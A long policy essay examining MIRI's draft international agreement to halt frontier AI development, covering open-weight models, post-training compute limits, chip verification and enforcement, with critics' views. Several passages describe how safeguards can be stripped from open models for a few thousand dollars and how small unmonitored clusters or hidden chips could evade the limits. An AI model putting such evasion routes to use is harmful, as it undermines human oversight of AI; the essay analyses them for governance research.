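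Even a reliable method of this kind would help more against weapons than against AI research. Knowledge about dangerous viruses is fairly separate from other subjects, and most users would not miss it. AI research depends largely on skill in programming, mathematics and designing experiments, which are among the main things people want from a capable model. A developer could leave out papers on machine learning, but a model that was good at everything else might learn the subject from documents its user supplied. Removing the underlying skills would make the model much weaker, and that alone might make it safe to publish.

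A useful standard for safeguards would compare the computation needed to restore a dangerous ability with the computation needed to build it from scratch. If an attacker needed as much computation to restore the ability in a published model as to train an equally dangerous one, the release would give the attacker no advantage, and governments could watch for the attack the same way they watch for training. Safeguards that someone can test until they break for tens of dollars fall far short of this standard.

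## How do the drafts treat weights that are already public?

Safeguards can help only with models that nobody has released yet. In their notes to Article IV of the November 2025 agreement, Scher and colleagues expect many people to have the weights of powerful models by the time the agreement takes effect, and concede that "it is not feasible to prevent people from using them". They think governments can still prevent large modifications to these models.

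By MIRI's count, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, all above the agreement's ceiling for new models. About 30 had passed 10²⁵ FLOP, according to a footnote in MIRI's May 2026 summary. Some of the models were closed, but anyone could download DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP) or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴).

### The limit on changes

A ceiling on training cannot affect a model that has already been trained. Both drafts therefore rely on the lower limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training, which covers any further training of a model that predates the agreement. Without that rule, a company could download a public model, continue its original training for another 9 × 10²³ FLOP, and stay under the ceiling.

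The November agreement lets people modify an existing model with up to 10²² FLOP without telling anyone. Between 10²² and 10²³ FLOP, they need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors and can use only techniques on the approved list. Using more than 10²³ FLOP is illegal.

The definitions leave two gaps. Prompting does not count as post-training because it does not change the weights, so people could keep finding better ways to use an old model. The definitions also set limits for each training run but don't specify whether successive runs on the same model add up. Ten owners could each train a public model in turn with slightly less than 10²² FLOP, for a total of almost 10²³ FLOP that nobody had to report. The Coalition Technical Body could presumably close this gap with a rule about totals, but it would have trouble tracing the history of weights passed between strangers.

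### How much the chip limit helps

The agreement leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, so the effectiveness of the post-training limit depends partly on how long such a cluster would take to exceed it. Scher and colleagues assume the chips use 8-bit numbers (FP8) and run at half their theoretical speed, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second for the whole cluster. They give the time needed to reach 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. The table adds the time for 10²³ FLOP, figures for a limit of 8 H100s, which they mention as a possible revision, and the estimated cost of renting the chips at an assumed $2.50 per chip-hour.

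| Computation | Rule for changing an existing model | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 8 H100s | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Approval needed above this | 7.3 days | 15 days | $7,000 |
| 10²³ FLOP | Illegal above this | 73 days | 146 days | $70,000 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Illegal (also the ceiling for new models) | 2 years | 4 years | $700,000 |

Scher and colleagues argue that the chip limit fits the training limits well, because an illegal run would take two years, which is impractically long. That is true of the ceiling for new models, but a group with a legal, unmonitored cluster could break the post-training limit in two and a half months. Halving the chip limit would make this slower but still practical. To make an illegal post-training run take two years as well, governments would have to monitor anything above 1.6 H100s. According to MIRI's summary, one H100 has three to ten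 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so a limit that low would start to affect people with a few good gaming computers.

The post-training limit therefore relies mostly on ordinary law enforcement. It should still work against companies, which have the most to lose and train their models in large data centres that inspectors would watch. Small groups would be harder to stop, and finding them would depend on informants and chip sales records.

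### What the limit would prevent

DeepSeek made R1 by post-training its earlier model V3 to reason at length before answering. Scher and colleagues put V3 at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴. These figures are rounded, but they suggest that turning V3 into R1 took several times the agreement's limit for post-training.

A more recent example is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a post on a Korean programming forum, Moonshot started from the same base as Kimi K3, whose weights it had published in July, and greatly increased the reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. It did no new pre-training but changed some of the data used in an intermediate stage. On Agent Arena, which ranks models by their performance on real users' tasks, K3.1 Pro scored 5.1% above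 the average model, compared with 0.9% above for K3.

This model uses about 104 billion of its weights for each word fragment. At six operations per weight, 10²³ FLOP would be enough to train it on about 160 billion fragments. If Moonshot used more than that, the agreement would have forbidden the upgrade, even though the starting model was already public.

Removing a model's refusals takes far less compute. The invented chatbot's light post-training, on a billion fragments, used 1/240 of the limit. In a November 2026 report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party say that people can strip the safeguards from a leading Chinese open-weight model for "a few thousand dollars in compute". At the rental price assumed above, that would usually buy less than 10²² FLOP, so nobody would have to report it. The post-training limit restrains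 how much more capable public models can become, but does very little to stop people from misusing the capabilities those models already have.

The agreement may not even keep public models at their present level. Companies could go on selling access to their best closed models, and other people could train public models on the answers. The House report finds that Chinese developers have already copied American capabilities this way, using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts. During a halt, closed models would stop improving while public ones could slowly approach them, 10²² FLOP at a time. Scher and colleagues do not discuss this possibility. Companies could make such copying harder by policing their customers, which would be easier if they no longer had to compete on new models.

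### What would stay open

The agreement explicitly allows several kinds of AI work. Data centres could keep running existing services, such as the versions of ChatGPT available when the agreement took effect. Anyone could train a new model with up to 10²² FLOP, which is enough to train a billion weights on about 1.7 trillion tokens. The agreement encourages research on particular applications, including drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks. The Coalition Technical Body could also authorise larger training runs for uses it considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

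Examples from Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) help show what the drafts would allow. Farmers in East Africa diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model small enough to run on a phone, and a broadcaster in New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori. Such work should remain legal, since the models are specialised and probably small. A public consortium in Switzerland trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and code. The consortium could keep distributing that model, but a more ambitious successor would need to stay below 10²⁴ FLOP, use approved techniques and get permission from two foreign governments.

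Other freedoms can only be inferred, because the articles do not mention them. People could apparently copy public weights, host them for customers, make small changes and publish the results. Researchers could study the weights to learn how models work, as long as they did not look for better ways to train new ones. Compressing a public model so that it runs on fewer chips also seems legal under the November agreement, which restricts research on training. The stricter treaty that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would restrict research on compression methods.

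Some uses of a permitted model would still be illegal. The agreement bans some research, and the ban presumably applies whether a person or a model does the work. Someone who asked a public model to design a better training algorithm would be breaking the law, though nobody would be monitoring the computer.

### The judgment of August 2025

Letting people keep weights that are already public matters little if existing models cannot do much harm, and in August 2025 Scher and colleagues saw no clear sign that running them could do much to advance superintelligence. But the best public models have improved a great deal since then, and the agreement would let people keep whatever was public on the day it took effect.

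*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranks Kimi K3.1 Pro as the best open-weight model in early December 2026, using an index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. It matched a score that a closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Moonshot almost certainly trained Kimi K3.1 Pro far above the agreement's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP. With 104 billion weights in use at a time, the model would have reached that ceiling after 1.6 trillion fragments, about a tenth of what the invented chatbot learned from.

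Other estimates of the gap are somewhat longer. In results published in May 2026, Epoch AI found that the leading open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January on its index of general capability. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the longer estimate may be more accurate. All of these comparisons use closed models that the public can already buy, and as Raschka points out, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

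For the concession, how capable open-weight models are matters more than exactly how far they trail closed ones. Even if they were ten months behind, the best open-weight models in December 2026 would match closed models from February 2026, six months after Scher and colleagues made their judgment. The concession now covers models more capable than any they were judging. A June 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, made a similar point about national security, arguing for assessing what Chinese models can do and not only how far behind they are (CNAS 2026).

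### Could these models do AI research?

None of these indexes measures how much a model would help someone build superintelligence. A rough substitute is the length of the software tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Using data from the research group METR, Mozilla estimates that open-weight models reach a given task length about 4.4 months after closed models, and that closed models had reached tasks of 8 to 12 hours. It also finds that task length doubles every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If that continued, the gap would close, but a few new models can change these growth rates considerably.

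Commercial use of open models has changed too. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work in early 2025. By August 2026, they considered the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 capable of many of the programming and agent tasks that had made Anthropic's business so large. Much of AI research is similar work, such as writing code, running experiments and finding out why they failed.

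Kimi K3.1 Pro still has large weaknesses, although it scores 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, which is almost the same as Claude Opus 5.5. On ProgramBench, which tests whether a model can rebuild whole programs, it scores 31.5%, compared with 65.0% for a leading closed model. ProgramBench is probably the better guide to research ability, because research involves long projects with little guidance.

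On this evidence, Scher and colleagues' judgment is no longer safe to rely on, though it may still be correct. A public model that can do a day's programming could help a banned research project. Whether it could substantially advance superintelligence also depends on how many experiments the project needs, since a violator with 16 chips could not run large ones. Finding out would require testing current models on AI research itself, under those limits.

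MIRI has not visibly revised its August 2025 judgment. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues wrote that their agreement would probably be sufficient if governments implemented it soon, but warned that "the technical situation could deteriorate" if they waited. MIRI's May 2026 summary keeps the same limits and does not discuss whether running public models has become more dangerous. The summary is short and informal, so the omission doesn't show that the team still holds its earlier view.

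### A test case in computer security

Scher and colleagues also assumed that no existing model could do catastrophic harm simply by running. That assumption looks weakest in computer security. The House report says that in September 2026 an American AI developer tested the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu. The model could build complete cyberattacks by itself about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model that its developer had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

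The report concludes that it is no longer safe to assume Chinese models are six months behind in this field. That conclusion relies heavily on one comparison, and other measurements find a slightly longer gap. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3, also from Zhipu and the strongest open-weight model on Epoch AI's security index, where closed models stood six to seven months earlier. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that Britain's AI safety institute found a gap of four to seven months. Whichever figure is right, a capability that one company withheld in the spring was publicly available by the autumn, and a halt that began now would leave it in use.

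The House report also gives an example of harm. In late September and early October, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to press accounts cited in the report, the attacker used an open-source Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The attack was serious, but far from the catastrophe Scher and colleagues had in mind.

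As a precaution, Moonshot removed security-related material from part of the training data and from the reinforcement learning before publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model's score on Moonshot's own test of writing attack code fell from 90.5% to 81.0%. It kept most of the ability, so the precaution reduced the danger only slightly.

### What it takes to run one

The size of the best open-weight models helps governments somewhat. An ordinary gaming computer cannot hold the weights of Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, for example. The model's download page lists 2.8 trillion of them. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026), a report on a Chinese technology site, gives their size as about 5.6 terabytes at full precision, or 1.4 terabytes when compressed to four bits per weight.

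Sixteen H100s cannot quite hold them either, since each chip has 80 gigabytes of memory and the cluster has 1.28 terabytes in total. The owner could keep part of the model in slower memory, but the model would then run much more slowly. The memory limit makes the unmonitored cluster less dangerous than an estimate based only on its arithmetic speed would suggest.

However, the agreement defines the chip limit by calculating speed rather than memory. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that memory matters for training but consider it less important than speed. NVIDIA's later H200 chip calculates as fast as an H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory. Sixteen of them would count as 16 H100-equivalents and hold 2.26 terabytes, more than enough for the compressed model. Under the earlier assumptions for the chatbot, they could do the arithmetic for about 150 copies working at once, though memory would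 probably reduce that number. Limiting memory too would address this case, at least until developers published smaller models with similar abilities.

Post-training needs much more memory than running a model, because the computer has to store several extra numbers for each weight it adjusts. With standard methods, full post-training of Kimi K3.1 Pro would take about 45 terabytes, far more than 16 chips of either kind can hold. Methods that adjust only a small set of added weights need less memory. They can change a model's behaviour, but may be less suitable for making it much more capable. The memory requirement therefore makes the post-training limit harder to break than the 73-day figure suggests for the largest public models, but not for the many smaller ones.

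Most people who use a model of this size will rent time in a data centre. Inspectors would watch those data centres during a halt, so they could at least learn who was running large public models. To find out what people were using the models for, inspectors would still have to examine the questions and answers.

### How widely the models have spread

American companies already depend on Chinese open-weight models. The main examples in the House report, which came out of a seven-month investigation, are Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for customer support. One assistant handles about 80,000 interactions a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the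 best American ones.

The chairmen of the two committees compare the situation to Huawei's, whose equipment Congress spent $5 billion to remove from American networks. They think models will be harder to remove, because a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. The American Action Forum, a think tank, reports that the Hugging Face website alone lists more than 113,000 models derived from Qwen.

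The chairmen worry about Chinese influence and security flaws, and their report is not about a halt, but it supports the practical part of Scher and colleagues' concession. If the US government has trouble finding out which American companies use a public model, an international agency could hardly expect to stop everyone in the world from using it.

*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) describes one of the chairmen's 12 recommendations, an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product. During a halt, governments could use these lists to find companies running a dangerous model, but not private users. The chairmen also want the United States to build its own open-weight models to compete with China's. If it did, more capable weights would be public by the time any agreement took effect.

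The chairmen write that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models. This could keep later models out of foreign hands, but foreign users would still have Kimi K3.1 Pro and its predecessors.

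## Could such a halt be agreed, verified and kept from abuse?

The longer governments take to agree on a halt, the more capable open-weight models will be when it begins. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for a halt is missing, but think leaders would act once they and their citizens understood the danger.

*If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* doubts that understanding would be enough. The book left the reviewer, who has a background in social science and national security, more worried about extinction, though not convinced, and its call for a treaty disappointed them: "A treaty cannot do the thing they ask." The reviewer's main precedent is the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal under which a UN commission would have supervised every nuclear project in the world and the United States would then have destroyed its own bombs. The plan failed, in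 conditions the reviewer considers much better than those facing an AI treaty now. Yudkowsky and Soares often compare AI to nuclear weapons but never mention the plan.

The Baruch Plan is a closer match for a halt than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which MIRI cites more often. That treaty let five powers keep their nuclear weapons, and the other countries that joined agreed not to build any. Under a halt, the two leading AI powers would have to give up something both are racing to build. The United States and the Soviet Union did limit their own arsenals in the START treaty of 1991. But each could still deploy 6,000 warheads, so a few hidden ones would have made little difference, whereas a single hidden superintelligence could be decisive.

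In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier draft, Scher (2025) said that such precedents show only that a halt would not be completely new. Governments own nuclear weapons, whereas private companies build AI, and the most useful AI is also the most dangerous. The market for CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, was worth about $10 billion when governments banned them, while Nvidia's shares alone were worth $4 trillion in 2025. Comparing a market's size with a company's share value overstates the gap, but the gap is still very large.

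Scher argues that while a nuclear weapon gives its owner an advantage, a misaligned superintelligence would kill its owner too, which favours a halt. Abecassis builds on this idea by presenting the agreement as a defensive military coalition, like those former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat. Such a coalition depends on its members seeing the same threat.

### The moves of November 2026

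On 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on all countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. Al Jazeera reported this in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. Guterres cannot bind any country to do this, and countries could adopt such a framework and still go on building more powerful AI.

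Two weeks earlier, six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Anthropic signed, but Amodei, who heads the company, rejected a pause three weeks later, so signing doesn't imply support for a halt.

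OpenAI's proposal of 30 November comes closest to MIRI's position. As The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want AI companies to agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

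This agreement would still be much weaker than a halt. Its limits would apply to AI that is already better than people, whereas Scher and colleagues want to stop development before AI can automate AI research. Companies would make the agreement among themselves, without inspectors or a way to restrain anyone who stayed out.

The companies also disagree about what to measure. OpenAI suggests perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan offered to collaborate but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. MIRI's drafts use the number of training operations, which is also a poor guide to ability, though inspectors can estimate it from the chips a training run uses and how long it takes.

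Scher and colleagues' scenario for reaching an agreement begins with a joint declaration by the American and Chinese leaders, and none of these three moves is such a declaration.

*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) criticizes a story in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. In the story, an AI can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, but there is no meaningful AI regulation and developers do no real safety testing. Kraus found this implausible because visible harms would have alarmed people long before AI became that capable. In November 2026, mathematicians proved the Riemann hypothesis with AI's help. By then companies were testing their models and governments were discussing oversight, as Kraus expected, but there was still no international limit on training.

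### Countries that refuse or cheat

In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that no government that understood the threat would reject a ban. They say North Korea built nuclear weapons but has not used them because its leaders do not want to die. They accept that a leader might risk a 5% chance of killing everyone for a 95% chance of great wealth and power, but they think those odds are wrong and that building superintelligence now would simply be suicide.

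This reply fits badly with Scher and colleagues' argument to governments that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt. A government that joined for that reason would see odds close to those on which Yudkowsky and Soares expect some leaders to gamble. It would want every other country to stop but might be tempted to continue in secret. The 10% argument is likely to persuade more governments than the book's argument, but it would therefore produce a less stable agreement.

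The philosopher William MacAskill, a critic of the book, doubts that the 10% argument has many supporters. In the discussion under *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he wrote that he doesn't know anyone who puts the risk at 10% and also thinks a global moratorium is the only workable way to reduce it.

MIRI's second reply does not require every leader to be convinced. In a post on countries that stay out of the agreement, its governance team argues that a coalition can succeed without universal membership if it controls chips, chip factories and access to cloud computing. The team first describes the risks from outsiders, who could hire away some of the few researchers able to advance frontier AI, or host secret projects for members. Their companies could undercut companies that had to pay for compliance. A country that thought it could reach superintelligence before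 anyone stopped it might race to do so, and members that doubted they could stop it might leave the agreement and race too.

The coalition's main defence is to keep chips from outsiders. The supply chain is concentrated even beyond TSMC and ASML, with SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron dominating the market for the fast memory that AI chips need. Chips also wear out and become obsolete, so an outsider's stock would shrink. Renting chips inside the coalition would not help an outsider run a banned project, because inspectors would monitor those chips. Members would get supervised computing power for useful work, and richer members would help poorer ones with the costs. Outsiders would face import bans on their AI services, and their researchers could be arrested for banned work.

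This is a good answer to a small or medium-sized country that refuses to join. MIRI accepts that such a country might eventually make up for its lack of chips with better algorithms, but expects that to take many years. The argument is weaker on published weights. MIRI says outsiders could not run the best existing models at a competitive cost, but a government lab or a terrorist group would not need to make a profit.

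The reply is much weaker on cheating by the United States or China. MIRI calls it "virtually impossible" for an outside country to make state-of-the-art AI hardware if the coalition includes both of them and their close allies. If either left, the remaining members would face a rival with many chips and, in China's case, a growing chip industry. The agreement requires a country to give up its chips before leaving, but nobody could make a superpower do that peacefully. Scher and colleagues mention stronger devices, such as kill switches that would let each country permanently disable the other's chips, but did not include them in the draft.

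MIRI wants countries to comply with a halt at least as well as they do with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That is a low standard for a halt. Scher and colleagues note that India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea got nuclear weapons outside the treaty, and they consider a single superintelligence built outside the agreement as dangerous as a mass nuclear exchange.

### Finding the chips

How much cheating matters depends on which clusters inspectors can find. The table shows how long each cluster would take to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the agreement's ceiling, and 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in the 2023 American executive order. It combines Scher and colleagues' estimates of which clusters governments could find with their figures for power use and training speed.

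| H100-equivalents | Power used by the chips | How easy to find | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 megawatts | Easy | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 7 megawatts | Probably fairly easy | 1 day | 4 months |
| 1,000 | 700 kilowatts | Unclear | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100 | 70 kilowatts | Perhaps quite difficult | 4 months | 32 years |
| 16 | 11 kilowatts | Difficult | 2 years | 200 years |

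Large sites can be detected from their size, waste heat and power lines. Scher and colleagues suggest visiting every aluminium smelter, because a smelter uses about as much electricity as a large data centre and could hide one. Epoch AI already publishes capacity estimates for the largest sites without having inspectors, which independently supports the claim that such sites can be detected. Satellites and electricity records are little use for finding clusters of 100 chips or fewer, so foreign inspectors would depend mainly on sales records, informants and intelligence about the black market.

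A government that hid 1,000 chips could therefore break the ceiling in under two weeks, possibly without being noticed. But a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about three years on those chips, so one such site could not quickly repeat the largest runs of recent years. Combining many hidden sites would be faster, which is one reason the agreement bans research on training across scattered clusters. Verification looks strong against projects that need tens of thousands of chips in one place but weak against much smaller ones.

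Chip smuggling makes this worse. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even 100,000 chips would fill a hundred hidden clusters of 1,000, and official sales records may not show where the smuggled chips went.

Scher conceded in 2025 that small data centres would be hard to verify. He worried that the American and Chinese governments might each set aside some chips and top scientists before inspectors arrived. A government with a year's warning could build a hidden site, and negotiating in stages, as Scher and colleagues suggest, would give governments that kind of warning.

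Once inspectors have found the chips, they have to check what the chips are doing. Scher said that research on this problem was at an early stage, with three substantial papers, one of them his own. The most convenient solution would be for chips to report their own activity securely. A 2024 report from the Center for a New American Security estimated that good versions would take two to five years to develop. More than a year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress and thought it would still take two to five years. Until such chips exist, inspectors would need regular physical access.

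Giving inspectors access to data centres is a political problem as well as a technical one. It is hard to imagine the United States or China letting the other's inspectors into an intelligence agency's data centre. The agreement allows lighter physical inspection at sensitive sites, with more automated monitoring to compensate. But a government would be most likely to hide a project at those sites, and Scher and colleagues admit that other members might resent the exception.

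### Research, surveillance and force

Stricter verification would require more power over people. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review in the libertarian magazine Reason, calls the book's demands "astoundingly casual authoritarianism". The reviewer objects to a complete ban on research into a technology that is already improving health and productivity, and thinks that having armed international bodies enforce the ban would put the world on a permanent wartime footing.

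The November agreement is milder on research than the book, but still severe for people who work on general AI. Penalties for banned research "may need to be severe", and Scher and colleagues suggest in a footnote that governments might extend the idea of crimes against humanity to researchers who deliberately try to build superintelligence. In its post on non-members, MIRI proposes discouraging researchers with sensitive knowledge from travelling to rogue states. It also proposes offering paid positions in safer research, as Western governments did for Soviet nuclear scientists after 1991.

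Scher compares limits on researchers' movements to US measures to stop military and intelligence staff from defecting. However, those staff accepted the restrictions when they took the job, while most AI researchers entered an open field and would have the restrictions imposed on them later.

A ban on research would also be hard to check, and Scher calls this one of the plan's "big question marks". Probably only a few hundred people are critical to frontier development, which would make it practical to interview them and keep track of where they work. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and tens of millions may have basic technical knowledge. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice a large secret effort, but a few people trying a new approach on ordinary computers could go unnoticed.

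Scher added that counting researchers works only while people do most of the research. AI now writes most of the leading companies' code and does a growing share of their research, so watching people reveals less than it did when he spoke.

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the power to control chips centrally, monitor training and track researchers. They reply that the present course is worse. If someone built a superintelligence that obeyed its owner, they write, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world, with little public oversight. A halt would give societies time to prevent that. They would limit abuse through narrow legal powers and transparency, along with the shared control that Barnett and Scher proposed.

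This reply is strongest for readers who think companies may soon build a superintelligence they can control. Reason's reviewer does not think today's language models are on the way to becoming dangerous agents, so on that view the new powers would do harm and bring no benefit. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a race to end in extinction, not dictatorship, so their case for a halt has to rest on the danger of extinction. Even a reader who accepts the comparison could prefer to limit the companies' power directly, without restricting research around the world.

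In the worst case, the halt would be enforced by military force. Yudkowsky and Soares write that if a country insists on going ahead, a limited strike would be justified to save humanity, as would even a war if that country escalates. They want governments to make the threat clear in advance, so that nobody has to carry it out. Under Article XII of the November agreement, members would promise not to treat another member's measured strike as a provocation or retaliate for it.

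Scher and colleagues cite actions against Iraq and Iran as precedents for strikes and sabotage, but neither country had nuclear weapons. We can learn little from these cases about whether anyone could safely bomb a data centre in China, Russia or the United States.

The safeguard against abuse is also weak in the most important cases. The Executive Council can act against a member whose strike was unnecessary or excessive, but it decides by consensus, so the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself. A smaller country would have no such veto and would have to rely on the two powers to judge each other's strikes honestly.

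### A shorter pause, and help from AI

Many of the book's critics also fear AI takeover but would use the time before superintelligence differently. Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible* (2025), reports that mainstream AI safety organisations see MIRI as giving up valuable work for policies that nobody can implement and that would wreck the world economy if anyone did. Scher and colleagues acknowledge costs to industry and financial markets but do not estimate them. Their agreement would keep existing AI services running, so the main loss would be investment and growth that depend on better models.

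Collier argues that MIRI's strict limits on chips follow from a belief that AI will jump suddenly from below human ability to far above it. People would then get one chance to align it and would learn little from earlier systems. If AI improves gradually instead, they can study each generation and prepare for the next. Yudkowsky denied that his argument needs a sudden jump. Collier later agreed that she had overstated the point, but still thinks the book's scenario needs a radical break between the first human-level AI and the systems before it.

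*I enjoyed most of IABIED* similarly predicts many opportunities to reduce the risk on the way to superintelligence, and favours putting most of the effort into using them. MacAskill thinks the book itself stakes humanity's future on a single approach.

Kraus thinks the best reason for optimism is that AI could speed up alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI able to solve alignment would be too dangerous to trust, and that people could not tell a correct solution from a wrong one. Kraus finds it hard to rule out a system capable enough to give useful ideas and aligned enough not to kill anyone.

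Scher and colleagues think the plan might work if companies were far more cautious than they are now, but they call relying on it an irresponsible gamble. Early human-level AIs might be unable to solve the problem quickly, and making them more capable would make them more dangerous. The plan also requires those AIs to be aligned already or to do good work despite being misaligned.

Results from August 2026 partly support each side. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported that AI agents at Anthropic had reduced ten measurable faults, including deception, in small models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. In *TASTE*, however, Baig, Joren and Benton tested how well models choose between pairs of safety proposals. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an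 estimated 77% for people. AI can already help when researchers know what to measure, but aligning a superintelligence may depend more on judging ideas that nobody can yet test.

Scher and colleagues are more flexible about the length of the halt than their critics suggest. They accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but say it might not be enough because nobody knows how hard alignment is. They also say governments would need years to deal with misuse, unemployment and the concentration of power. Their open-ended agreement lets leaders decide later that a shorter halt was enough, and provides for a review conference every three years.

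A halt could also slow the alignment research meant to allow the halt to end. Many of the experiments need capable models, and methods for controlling a model can overlap with methods for improving it. The agreement lets the Coalition Technical Body approve larger training runs for safety evaluations, which would help if it approved them readily.

A short pause and a long one would need much the same first steps: a deal between the United States and China, a register of chips, and inspectors at the large data centres. But a short pause would be much easier to enforce. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the training limits would stay fairly effective for about four years. A halt lasting decades would work only if the research ban also held, which is the part Scher is least sure anyone could verify.

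## Do critics accept that powerful weights must stay closed?

Critics who answer MIRI directly write mostly about treaties, surveillance and how much time is left, and say little about published weights. None of the writers below addresses Barnett and Scher's question of how much proliferation would make an off switch infeasible. Jeremy Howard comes closest to a direct reply, because his 2023 essay against licensing AI models cites Yudkowsky's call for air strikes on unauthorised data centres. The others defend open models in general, respond to someone other than MIRI, or share MIRI's fear of an AI takeover but disagree about tactics.

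Most critics accept that nobody can recall published weights and that users can remove the safeguards. They disagree with MIRI about how dangerous such models are and whether keeping the weights closed would do more good than harm.

### Marginal risk

Scholars from Stanford and other institutions published Stanford HAI's *Response to NTIA's Request for Comment on Dual Use Open Foundation Models* on 27 March 2024, the date of MIRI's letter to NTIA. They urged policymakers to build on the benefits of open models and to study their marginal risk, meaning the danger they add. NTIA later judged releases by their marginal risk.

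Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, had set out a method for this a month earlier. Their paper is a general analysis of open models, not a reply to MIRI. It divides an assessment into six steps and works through two examples, condensed here:

| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Sexual images of real people, made without consent |
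|---|---|---|
| Threat | Hackers, from individuals to states, look for flaws to attack | Individuals and online groups alter pictures of public figures or people they know |
| Risk without open models | Attackers already have automated tools, some of them free | People already use Photoshop and face-swapping; one bot made over 100,000 images |
| Existing defences | Defenders run the same tools, and companies pay for reports of flaws | Platforms remove known images, but the software runs on ordinary devices |
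| What open models add | No known successful use by attackers | Vast numbers of images, made by people without special skills |
| Defending against the addition | AI also helps defenders search their own code | Nobody can withdraw the models, but platforms can remove images and specialised versions |
| Main assumption | Defenders keep better access to the best tools | Misuse of released models will continue whatever later models do |
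| Marginal risk in early 2024 | Low | Considerable |

Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six left out part of the analysis. For example, researchers might show that an open model gives accurate facts about a dangerous virus, without checking whether a web search gives the same facts.

The verdict on software flaws needs redoing. It rested on the assumption that the balance between attackers and defenders would not change dramatically as models improved, but by September 2026 an open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks by itself. An analyst can repeat the six steps with new evidence, but few people do. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) still recommends comparing models with existing tools but finds that most evaluations do not do this systematically. It also warns that a comparison on the day of release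 cannot establish how much harm will follow, partly because users can fine-tune the model later.

Kapoor and colleagues' method is better for assessing misuse than for MIRI's concern, which is whether governments could still stop AI development later. Their examples compare what an attacker can do with and without the open model, and they state in a footnote that they do not consider AI takeover.

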